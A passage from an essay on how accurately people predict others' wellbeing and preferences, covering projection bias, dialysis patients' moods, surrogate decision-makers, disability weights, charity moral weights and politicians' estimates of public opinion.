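If people overlook these defences, that would explain why they overestimate the effects of bad events more than those of good events, which don't call for any defence. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also arise because losing a job or a partner is a bigger event than gaining one.

The two explanations, focalism and neglect of adaptation, can lead to different remedies, and researchers have tried both on healthy people's forecasts of life with an illness. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) reports that exercises that widened people's attention beyond the illness made their estimates of patients' quality of life even lower, and so less accurate. When people thought carefully about adaptation, their estimates could move closer to what patients reported. Neglect of adaptation therefore looks like the better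 explanation for errors in forecasts about illness, even if focalism matters more for forecasts about football.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study that followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. Before the patients knew whether they would receive one, they predicted their quality of life a year later with and without a transplant. Those who got a kidney were worse off than they had predicted, and those who didn't were better off than they had predicted. These patients already knew kidney disease well, so unfamiliarity with illness can't fully explain their errors.

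People can make a similar mistake when they judge someone else's life. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of estimating how happy a blind person is. A sighted person can't feel what the blind person feels, and so tends to imagine going blind. The sighted person is then judging by their own reaction, as in the projection experiments, and is picturing the start of blindness rather than life with it. The first weeks may be terrible but a poor guide to how a blind person feels in the tenth year.

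### A formula for projection bias

A third explanation is that people's present state influences their forecasts. Hungry people buy too much food, for instance, as if they would be just as hungry all week. Loewenstein and colleagues propose that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They write the satisfaction a person gets from an experience *c* as *u*(*c*, state). The state can be anything that alters the person's tastes, such as hunger, an addiction, or being used to an illness. The person's forecast is then a weighted average:

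predicted utility = (1 − α) · *u*(*c*, future state) + α · *u*(*c*, present state)

The weight α ranges from 0, where the forecast is correct, to 1, where the person assumes their tastes won't change at all.

Suppose that the experience is life on dialysis. Someone who has got used to it would rate it at 70 out of 100, and someone who has not would rate it at 30. If α is 0.4, a healthy person who tries to predict life as an experienced patient will arrive at

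0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 + 12 = 54.

This person expects to adapt, but by 24 points instead of 40. The forecast is 16 points too low, which is α times the difference between the two ratings. For a given α, the error grows with the distance between the forecaster's state and the state they are imagining.

The clearest evidence comes from familiar short-term changes, such as hunger. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. They also knew whether the snack would arrive at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry or full. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

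| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Of the workers who were full when they chose and would be full when the snack came, 26% wanted the unhealthy snack. They had no change of state to predict, so hungry workers choosing for the same time should have matched them, but 42% of the hungry workers wanted it. If these percentages stand in for the strength of people's tastes, α is (42 − 26) / (78 − 26), or about 0.3, for the hungry workers, and (78 − 56) / (78 − 26), or about 0.4, for full workers choosing for a hungry time.

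People make errors of about the same size when they predict someone else's tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who owned a coffee mug would sell it for $6.37 on average, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. The owners thought buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers thought owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two true prices, and both imply an α of about 0.45. Even a difference as small as owning a mug for a few minutes led people to misjudge each other.

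These values of α are rough because they come from group averages, and Loewenstein and colleagues do not expect one value to fit every change of state. They also mention a possible exception to their rule that people correctly predict the direction of change. People expect to get used to noise, but some studies suggest it irritates them more over time.

### Life with illness or disability

In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Healthy people put life on dialysis at 0.39. Researchers have since found similar gaps for other serious conditions. Healthy people may rate these conditions too low, but patients may also rate them too high, perhaps to reassure the people who care for them or because they remember their good moments better than their bad ones.

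Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to settle the question by measuring mood as it happened. Their 49 patients had kidney failure and spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers compared them with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and they rated their mood in the moment before the beep, from very unpleasant (−2) to very pleasant (2). Patients answered an average of 39 times and healthy people 43 times.

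At the end of the week, participants read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what share of their time they would spend in each mood if they were that patient. Nearly all the healthy participants had to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney disease.

| | Patients | Healthy people |
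|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate of a typical week, before the study | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy participants thought they would feel worse than neutral on average. The patients felt better than neutral, and their measured mood was only 0.13 points lower than the healthy group's, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 points, so a small real difference is possible, but not one close to the drop of about one point that the healthy participants expected.

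The patients did not exaggerate their own moods. Healthy people slightly underestimated their own, which might lead them to underestimate other people's too, but this could explain only a small part of the gap.

The patients may not have been typical, since only about a third of those the researchers approached agreed to take part. However, patients who declined rated their usual mood at 0.74 in a short questionnaire, close to the participants' measured average. The participants had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years, and all for at least three months. The study therefore provides little evidence about the early weeks of treatment, and it leaves out patients who had died.

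A harder problem is that people may use the same scale differently. A patient may call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant", because the patient has come to expect less. Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they doubted it because other research found an even larger gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings when the points on the scales were more precisely defined. If vague labels explained the gap, clearer labels should have narrowed it.

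Medical training does not seem to prevent the error. Gerhart and colleagues surveyed emergency nurses, technicians and doctors in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994). Only 18% of the staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, compared with 92% of people who had such an injury. Only 17% expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the injured people reported one. Emergency staff see patients in the first hours after an accident and may never meet them again, so their expertise could make the transition to disability easier to picture, but not the life that follows.

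Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising US doctors in *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (2021). About 82% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. The result shows that this belief is widespread but not whether it is accurate, because the researchers did not ask for an estimate they could check against patients' reports. The doctors could be right that quality of life is worse on average and still exaggerate the difference. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas analysed two national surveys that followed people for years and found that long-term disability brought lasting falls in life satisfaction. How well people adapt to dialysis is therefore a poor guide to how well they adapt to serious conditions in general.

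### Whether the wording of the question creates the error

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time later. When that time comes, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general and don't mention the event. Levine and colleagues argue that many people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about the loss. If so, the study compares their forecast of how they will feel about the loss with their later report of how happy they are in general.

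Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers surveyed 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain. Half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to the forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 9, McCain supporters predicted about 3 with either wording, and Obama supporters about 7.5.

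How accurate the forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When Levine and colleagues asked students how they were feeling in general, McCain supporters were much happier than they had predicted, and Obama supporters were less happy. When they asked about Obama's election, McCain supporters were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier. The correlation between forecasts and reports was 0.89 for feelings about the election and 0.30 for feelings in general.

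In a follow-up study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the forecasting question. Between 75% and 81% of those who had read the "in general" version said they thought it was about the election. Wording also mattered in a study of exam grades. Students predicted an average happiness of 4.33 out of 9 for the week after a disappointing grade. The average forecast was 5.14 in another group, who first answered a separate question about how they would feel about the grade itself, which made it clear that the general question was about something else.

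Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants in total. They expressed the overestimation in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When researchers asked after a delay, the average overestimation was 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they asked immediately after the event, it was 0.16 for general feelings and −0.01 for feelings about the event.

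Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, miscoded others, and mixed ordinary conditions with ones designed to remove the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, reported that these corrections raised the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. For immediate questions, the corrected figure was 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine and colleagues rejected much of the recoding, but pointed out that the largest errors still occurred when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay.

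The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted even two minutes, which Wilson and Gilbert thought made no sense because people would surely still be thinking about the event. So Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment using a newspaper article about a child's death. People who read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the full article reported 4.33 straight away, 3.41 after answering two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

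Feelings can evidently fade within minutes, which supports treating such short gaps as delays. The immediate result is weaker evidence that people forecast accurately, because the difference between 4.92 and 4.33, though not statistically significant, amounts to 0.29 standard deviations, not far from the lower of Wilson and Gilbert's corrected figures.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on. They disagree about how much of this error comes from misunderstanding the question, and about how well people predict their feelings towards the event itself. General mood often matters more when deciding on behalf of others, because patients do not spend all day thinking about their illness. A policymaker who judges how bad life with a condition is by imagining how it feels to think about the condition will misjudge that life, even if the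 error began with misunderstanding the question.

The dialysis study is less open to this objection than most. Riis and colleagues asked people to divide their time among five moods, so participants would have found it hard to mistake the question for one about their feelings towards kidney disease. The healthy participants still expected to spend much more of their time in a bad mood than the patients did.

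### Everyday forecasts and recent research

Studies of dramatic events may make people seem worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people in Australia each evening how they would feel the next day, then checked their mood up to nine times that day. On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated their positive feelings by only about 3 points. They also had some idea of which days would be better than others. When someone's forecast was 10 points more positive than usual for them, their mood the next day was on average 2.6 points more positive than usual.

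People who forecast higher moods than others also tended to have higher moods, and this relationship was much stronger. Moeck and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that also found that people's forecasts are often wrong about the level of their feelings but give some indication of which feelings will be stronger.

Recent work also supports the difference Gilbert and colleagues reported between good and bad events. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists results from studies published over the previous few years. Of 21 results on unpleasant feelings, 16 showed overestimation and two showed underestimation. For pleasant feelings, six showed overestimation and another six showed at least some underestimation. The list is selective and some of the results come from the same papers, so it cannot replace a meta-analysis. It does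 suggest that people overestimate their future unhappiness fairly consistently, but that this pattern does not extend to all emotions.

### Patients who have adapted but want to be healthy

Dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues were nearly as happy as healthy people, but they believed that kidney failure had made them less happy. They reported an average mood of 0.70 during the week and thought it would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill. This may be another forecasting error, with patients not realising how far they had adapted to the illness, because the healthy participants' measured mood was only 0.83.

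But mood is only part of what people want from their health. Riis and colleagues mention meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A patient who can't travel far from a clinic may be cheerful most of the time and still miss travelling. The patients' average score of 0.56 in Sackett and Torrance's study also falls well short of perfect health. Researchers often obtain such scores by asking how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. By that method, a patient with a score of 0.56 would give up more than four of ten years of life to be free of dialysis and the disease.

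Economists call experienced wellbeing "experience utility" and the value that people's choices reveal "decision utility". *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) examines what adaptation implies for using these measures in public policy. Policymakers also have to decide whose ratings should set the weights for different illnesses. An official who relied only on patients' mood ratings might conclude that kidney transplants are a low priority. One who relied only on healthy people's forecasts would fund transplants in the mistaken belief that dialysis patients are miserable, but that decision would be closer to what the patients themselves would choose.

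## Doctors, relatives and aid organisations compared with the people they decide for

Unlike most dialysis patients, patients in a coma or with advanced dementia can't tell their doctors whether they want to continue treatment, so someone else has to decide for them. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative. Some patients name their surrogate in advance, and for the rest, state rules rank relatives by how closely they are related. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. The surrogate must therefore predict what one particular person would want, and researchers can test how accurate such predictions are.

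### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what treatment they would want, so they recruit patients who can still make decisions and ask them to imagine being unable to. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer.

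*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

Talking about treatment in advance did not improve accuracy in that review either, but two small studies suggest it can help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. In a 1997 study, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The studies had only 50 and 60 pairs, and families who talk about death may also know each other better in other ways.

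A score of 68% looks better than a coin flip, but accuracy scores can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes that shares its main title with the 2006 review, questioned 200 pairs. In the first scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted their choices with 96% accuracy. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that their patient would. If the researchers had paired each surrogate with a random patient from the study, the expected accuracy would still have been

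0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1%.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. In another scenario, patients decided whether to join a clinical trial whose design changes as results come in. They were much more divided, the surrogates were right only 49% of the time, and kappa was −0.02.

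According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, published in June 2026, surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. The stroke results fit that claim but may not apply to every decision, because many people have told their family something about life support and few have told them what they think about clinical trials.

Some surrogates may predict badly what patients want because they are not trying to predict it. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. A surrogate who knowingly overrules the patient's wishes hasn't made a prediction error, although the patient may still get unwanted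 treatment.

Surrogates' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a study of African American dialysis patients cited in the same work, only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with how confident they felt.

Doctors understand the treatments better than relatives do, but they know less about the patient. Several studies have found that doctors predict patients' choices even less accurately than surrogates do, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

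### Predictions based on what most people want

In the same 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as relatives could. They based it on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

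The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It predicted patients' choices correctly in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates did so in 78.4%. The surrogates knew the patient's age, religion and past remarks. The rule used none of this information, so it is a base rate of the kind described in the first section.

This test was easy for both the surrogates and the rule. The researchers left out scenarios that the surveys did not cover, and the surrogates scored ten points higher on the remaining ones than in the full review. Where a scenario gave no exact odds of recovery, as many did not, the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the description sounded bad and acceptance if it sounded good, which gave them some room for judgement.

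The rule and the relatives could also be wrong about different patients, even if they are equally accurate on average. The rule makes the same prediction for everybody in a given scenario, so it is wrong about every patient who wants the opposite. If nine people in ten would refuse treatment in a coma, it predicts refusal for the tenth too, even if that person has told their family to keep treatment going. A relative might predict this patient's wishes correctly but make a mistake about someone more typical.

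Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed "patient preference predictor" in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (March 2026) describes how it would work. Large surveys would record people's characteristics, values and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from those of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using large language models to make predictions specific to the individual.

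*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argued in April 2026 that such tools could matter most when no option is medically superior and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A rule based on the majority also helps least in these cases. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reported in June 2026 that research had not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. The case for personalised predictors therefore rests mostly on the 2007 result for a much simpler rule, and on the hope that more data will improve it.

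About 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to a systematic review cited in the same article, and this makes the task harder for every predictor. Even a perfect record of what someone wanted last year would sometimes be wrong about what they want now. A healthy person's wishes about a future illness may also reflect the forecasting errors described in the previous section.

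### Why patients may still want relatives to decide

Accuracy studies compare the surrogate's choice of treatment with the patient's, but patients can also have preferences about who decides. A father may want his daughter to decide because he trusts her to respond to unforeseen circumstances, or because she will have to live with the result. If so, using a computer's prediction to overrule her may lead to the treatment he would have chosen and still go against his wishes.

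Shalowitz and colleagues say that using surrogates seems consistent with how patients want decisions made for them. They add that this practice respects the family's place in the patient's life and may comfort relatives at a difficult time. They leave open whether patients care more about who decides or about which treatment they get. Some patients may care about both and want relatives to decide with the help of a prediction.

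Making these decisions can also harm relatives. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a 2011 review by Wendler and Rid of 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, which found that surrogates often suffered emotionally for months, and sometimes for years. A patient who knew this might prefer to spare a daughter the decision, or at least not leave her to make it alone. Another review, *Family decision making at end of life* (2005), found that people preferred to have several family members involved in decisions rather than a single surrogate.

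*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many interviewees thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. Earlier research found strong support for predictors among patients, so patients and surrogates may disagree about how much weight to give a prediction.

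### Putting numbers on illness

Health planners can't consult every patient, but they have to compare very different illnesses. Many use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which equals one lost year of healthy life. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 count as two lost years.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm diseases do worldwide, originally took these weights from panels of health professionals. The panels answered trade-off questions, such as how many blind people would have to gain a year of life to equal the benefit of 1,000 healthy people gaining a year. An answer of 2,500 would mean that a year with blindness is worth 1,000/2,500, or 0.4, of a healthy year, which gives blindness a weight of 0.6. Blindness still had that weight in 2008, according to GiveWell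 (2020), an American organisation that researches and recommends charities.

The 2010 edition of the study replaced the panels with surveys of about 30,000 people. Interviewers questioned households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and telephoned people in the United States. Others answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people's health problems and said which person was healthier. The weight for blindness fell to 0.195, but some others rose. The weight for heroin dependence went from about 0.25 to 0.64.

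The study changed the question as well as the people who answered it, so its results don't by themselves show that the professionals had misjudged the public. Wording alone can have a large effect. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 in the 2010 edition to about 0.2 in the 2013 edition, after researchers rewrote the description to mention loneliness and difficulty communicating. Nobody had asked the original panels to predict the public's answers, and most survey respondents had no more experience of blindness than the professionals did.

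The choice of weight can change which programme ranks first. GiveWell (2025) gives a simplified example of treating 100 children born with clubfoot, a deformity that makes walking difficult. It uses a weight of 0.237 and assumes the benefit lasts 50 years. Suppose another programme could prevent 100 cases of blindness for 50 years at the same cost.

| Programme | Disability weight | Healthy years gained |
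|---|---|---|
| Treating clubfoot | 0.237 | 100 × 50 × 0.237 = 1,185 |
| Preventing blindness, old weight | 0.6 | 100 × 50 × 0.6 = 3,000 |
| Preventing blindness, 2010 weight | 0.195 | 100 × 50 × 0.195 = 975 |

With the old weight, preventing blindness does more than twice as much good as treating clubfoot, but with the newer one it does slightly less good than treating clubfoot, even though neither condition has changed. GiveWell checks whether such weights seem reasonable before using them, but this check also relies on somebody's judgement.

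### The World Bank's test of its own staff

For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank tested how well its staff understood poor people's views. Staff predicted how people in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima would respond to several statements, and the Bank compared these predictions with residents' actual responses. The chapter on this research drew on 1,850 Bank staff, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *WDR 2015 mind over matter* (2015).

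One statement was "Vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization." In Nairobi, 11% of poor residents agreed with it, but 42% of the Bank's staff had predicted that most of them would. The 42% is the share of staff who misjudged the majority view, not their estimate of how many poor people would agree, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the size of their error. Kenya's immunisation rate of over 80% also suggests that suspicion of vaccines was not widespread.

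The staff also expected poor people to feel more helpless and less in control of their future than they said they did. The poorest third of residents gave much the same answers as richer residents, and described themselves much as the Bank's staff described themselves. Some residents may have given interviewers more cheerful answers than they believed, but this would explain the staff's error only if poor people did so more than everyone else.

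This is the opposite of projection. The staff would have been more accurate about helplessness and control if they had relied on their own answers. The result fits the earlier finding that people project less onto groups they do not belong to.

Working closer to poor people didn't seem to help. Staff in country offices gave about the same answers as staff at headquarters, and those who worked directly on poverty did no better than those who worked on other issues. One possible remedy the World Bank mentions is "village immersion", in which senior officials live and work with villagers for a week. This is much closer contact than working in a country office, but the staff results are a reason to test whether it works.

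The Bank also found that its staff and Nairobi residents weigh money against time differently. It asked staff whether they would drive 45 minutes to save $50 on a watch. They were less willing when the watch was more expensive, which made the discount a smaller percentage of the price. When researchers asked people in Nairobi a similar question about a mobile phone, the phone's price made no difference to their answers at any income level. This is a value gap, but a planner unaware of it could misjudge whether people will travel to a distant clinic to save a small fee.

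The chapter retells a case from Lesotho in which planners did misjudge what people valued. The planners saw cattle as goods to sell, and fenced off grassland for farmers who would raise them commercially. Local people valued owning cattle more than having cash. Within a year, someone had cut the fence and stolen the gates, everyone's animals were grazing on the land, and the manager's office had burned down.

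### Recipients' views on saving lives and raising incomes

GiveWell uses "moral weights" to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor people money. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. For several years it asked its staff for their own weights and used the median. By August 2019, preventing the death of a child under five counted for 48 units and preventing the death of anyone older counted for 85.

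GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people like those its charities serve. Between May and September 2019, interviewers questioned 1,820 people in poor households in Kenya and Ghana, 44% of whom could read and write (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*).

In the first method, people said what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. They imagined a new disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would cut the number to 15. They could pay in small instalments over the ten years, so that a lack of cash now would not lower their answers. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that people would pay about $204 on average to reduce the risk for a child under five. At that rate, 200 people would pay about $40,800 in total to prevent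 one expected death. Dividing this by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year, gives a moral weight of 143.

In the second method, people chose between two programmes for their community. One might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. As long as people chose the programme that saved an extra child, interviewers kept adding cash transfers to the other. About 54% eventually switched to the programme with more cash, and 8% always chose it. The remaining 38% never chose it, even when it offered $10 million in transfers.

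| Source of the weights | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff median, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 |

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that, averaged across its two methods, respondents valued preventing a young child's death 4.9 times as highly as the median GiveWell staff member did, and an older person's death 1.7 times as highly. This gap mostly reflects a difference in values, because the staff were giving their own moral judgements. But the survey did contradict GiveWell's belief that recipients might prefer to save adults, who care for others and earn money. Respondents put young children first.

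GiveWell moved partway towards the survey's results. In November 2019 it gave all deaths a weight of 100, and said the change had little effect on its recommendations for that year. But IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says the survey pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. Both accounts could be true over different periods, since GiveWell kept the higher value for saving lives in later years.

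In 2020, GiveWell needed separate weights for each age. It surveyed about 70 of its largest donors, and their answers counted for 60% of the new weights. The years of life lost at each age counted for another 30%. GiveWell used these in place of the IDinsight survey's results by age, which were too erratic. For example, respondents appeared to value children aged seven and eight far more than those aged six or nine. One employee's weights, used in place of the staff's, counted for the last 10%.

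GiveWell chose the donors' answers mainly because it found them the most plausible. They were also very similar to the employee's. There were good reasons to distrust the survey, but an organisation that judges answers by how plausible its staff find them will tend to favour people who think like them. GiveWell has acknowledged that the donors knew little about recipients' lives.

### Whether respondents understood the questions

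When first asked, only 34% of respondents knew that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk. After up to two explanations, 92% got it right. The estimates of willingness to pay used only the roughly 63% of respondents who passed a set of easier checks. People in rich countries make this kind of mistake too. On one of the easier questions, 84% of respondents were right the first time, compared with 88% in an earlier study in the United States and Canada.

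Even the people who passed the checks had trouble with the size of the risk. Cutting a risk by 10 in 1,000 should be worth about twice as much as cutting it by 5 in 1,000. In the survey by Redfern and colleagues, people asked first about the smaller cut offered $452 on average for their own protection, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Those asked first about the larger cut offered $668, only about one and a half times as much. These answers imply that a life is worth about $90,000 in the first group and $67,000 in the second. In a small earlier trial, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay.

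Asking people to choose between programmes avoids small probabilities, but the method has other problems. People may have felt that choosing cash over a child's life would make them look callous. The results also depended heavily on respondents who never switched their choice. In Ghana, where 52% always chose to save more lives, one life was valued at about 201 transfers of $1,000, compared with 14.5 in Kenya, where 24% did so. Both figures had very wide margins of error. When respondents chose between saving people of different ages, the statistical model implied that saving someone over 40 was worse than saving nobody. The respondents' own average age was 40, so this result reflects the method more than their values.

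Those who never switched may have understood the question. Many respondents told interviewers that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life. GiveWell accepts that this might be a true preference, but says it doesn't help divide up a budget. A weight has to be a finite number, and these respondents rejected the idea that one exists.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes pilot surveys in Kenya and India in 2025 that were meant to get clearer answers. Interviewers gave people more time to think, had them explain the questions back, and tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers, almost the same share as in Kenya in 2019. If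 confusion were the main cause, the extra explanation should have reduced refusals. The stable share fits better with a moral conviction, although a lasting wish to look good to interviewers could also explain it. For future surveys, IDinsight suggests letting people discuss such choices in groups, which would come closer to measuring their considered preferences.

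## Politicians' estimates checked against opinion polls

Because voters can remove them from office, politicians have a stronger reason than most doctors or aid workers to know what people want. Political scientists test whether politicians know this by surveying members of the public on whether they support a policy, and surveying politicians on what percentage of the public supports it.

The survey of politicians and the opinion poll have to match in wording, timing and population. Otherwise, a politician's correct estimate may look wrong. Matching the population is difficult in the United States, where politicians represent districts and even a large national poll reaches few people in each. Researchers often estimate district opinion instead. They use a national survey to work out how support varies with age, race, education and place, then weight the results by the mix of people in each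 district.

### 866 politicians in four countries

Walgrave and colleagues used this design in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Between March 2018 and September 2019, interviewers met 866 politicians, mostly members of national and regional parliaments. They answered on a computer with the interviewer in the room, so their staff couldn't answer for them. Where the software recorded times, the politicians spent nearly half a minute on each proposal, so they don't seem to have rushed. About three quarters of those approached in Belgium and Switzerland took part, but only 17% in Canada and 15% in Germany.

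The Swiss politicians did not estimate national opinion. Without them and a few people who skipped questions, 488 politicians estimated how the general public felt about eight proposals. (In Belgium, "the public" meant the politician's own region, Flanders or Wallonia.)

| | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 17.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Majorities placed wrongly, out of eight | 2.3 (29%) | 2.7 (34%) |

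Nearly even splits in public opinion explain only some of the cases where politicians misjudged which side the majority was on. In 70% of these cases, at least 60% of citizens were on the same side. About one politician in five got four or more of the eight majorities wrong, which is no better than flipping a coin.

Random guesses would have missed by about 31 points, so the politicians did about 13 points better than chance and the citizens about 10 points better. By this measure, ordinary citizens know roughly three quarters as much about public opinion as politicians do. They may have learned it from the news or from conversations. Only the remaining quarter could come from constituency meetings, canvassing, party polls and other sources specific to a politician's job.

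Answering 50% every time is a harder benchmark to beat than random guessing. The formula for random guesses in the first section can be rewritten as 25 + *d*²/100, where *d* is the distance between true support and 50%. In Wallonia, random guesses would have missed by 28.6 points on average, so *d*² averaged 360 and *d* averaged at most √360, or 19 points. Since *d* is also the error from answering 50%, that rule would have missed by at most 19 points on average, while Walloon politicians missed by 15.8. In Germany, the same calculation gives at most 26.5 points for the rule, and the politicians missed by 20.3. These are upper limits, so the rule may have done as well as the politicians or better.

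Politicians' estimates of support among their own party's voters were off by about 20 points, slightly worse than their estimates for the general public. Walgrave and colleagues suggest that party voters agree with one another less than politicians think. Politicians who misread the general public also tended to misread their own voters, so they were not specialising in one group at the expense of the other.

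The study measured only how well politicians knew the level of support at one moment. They may be better at noticing when opinion shifts or sensing which issues people care about most. Walgrave and colleagues also thought that party leaders might judge public opinion better than other politicians, but 2025 research by Walgrave and others found that leaders misperceive it too.

### Overestimating conservatism

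If politicians' errors pointed in random directions, many would cancel out in a parliament of several hundred people, but errors in a shared direction would not. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, tested whether candidates for US state legislatures, many of whom already held office, erred in a shared direction, using 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014. The table shows the results for 2014.

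| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Banning assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
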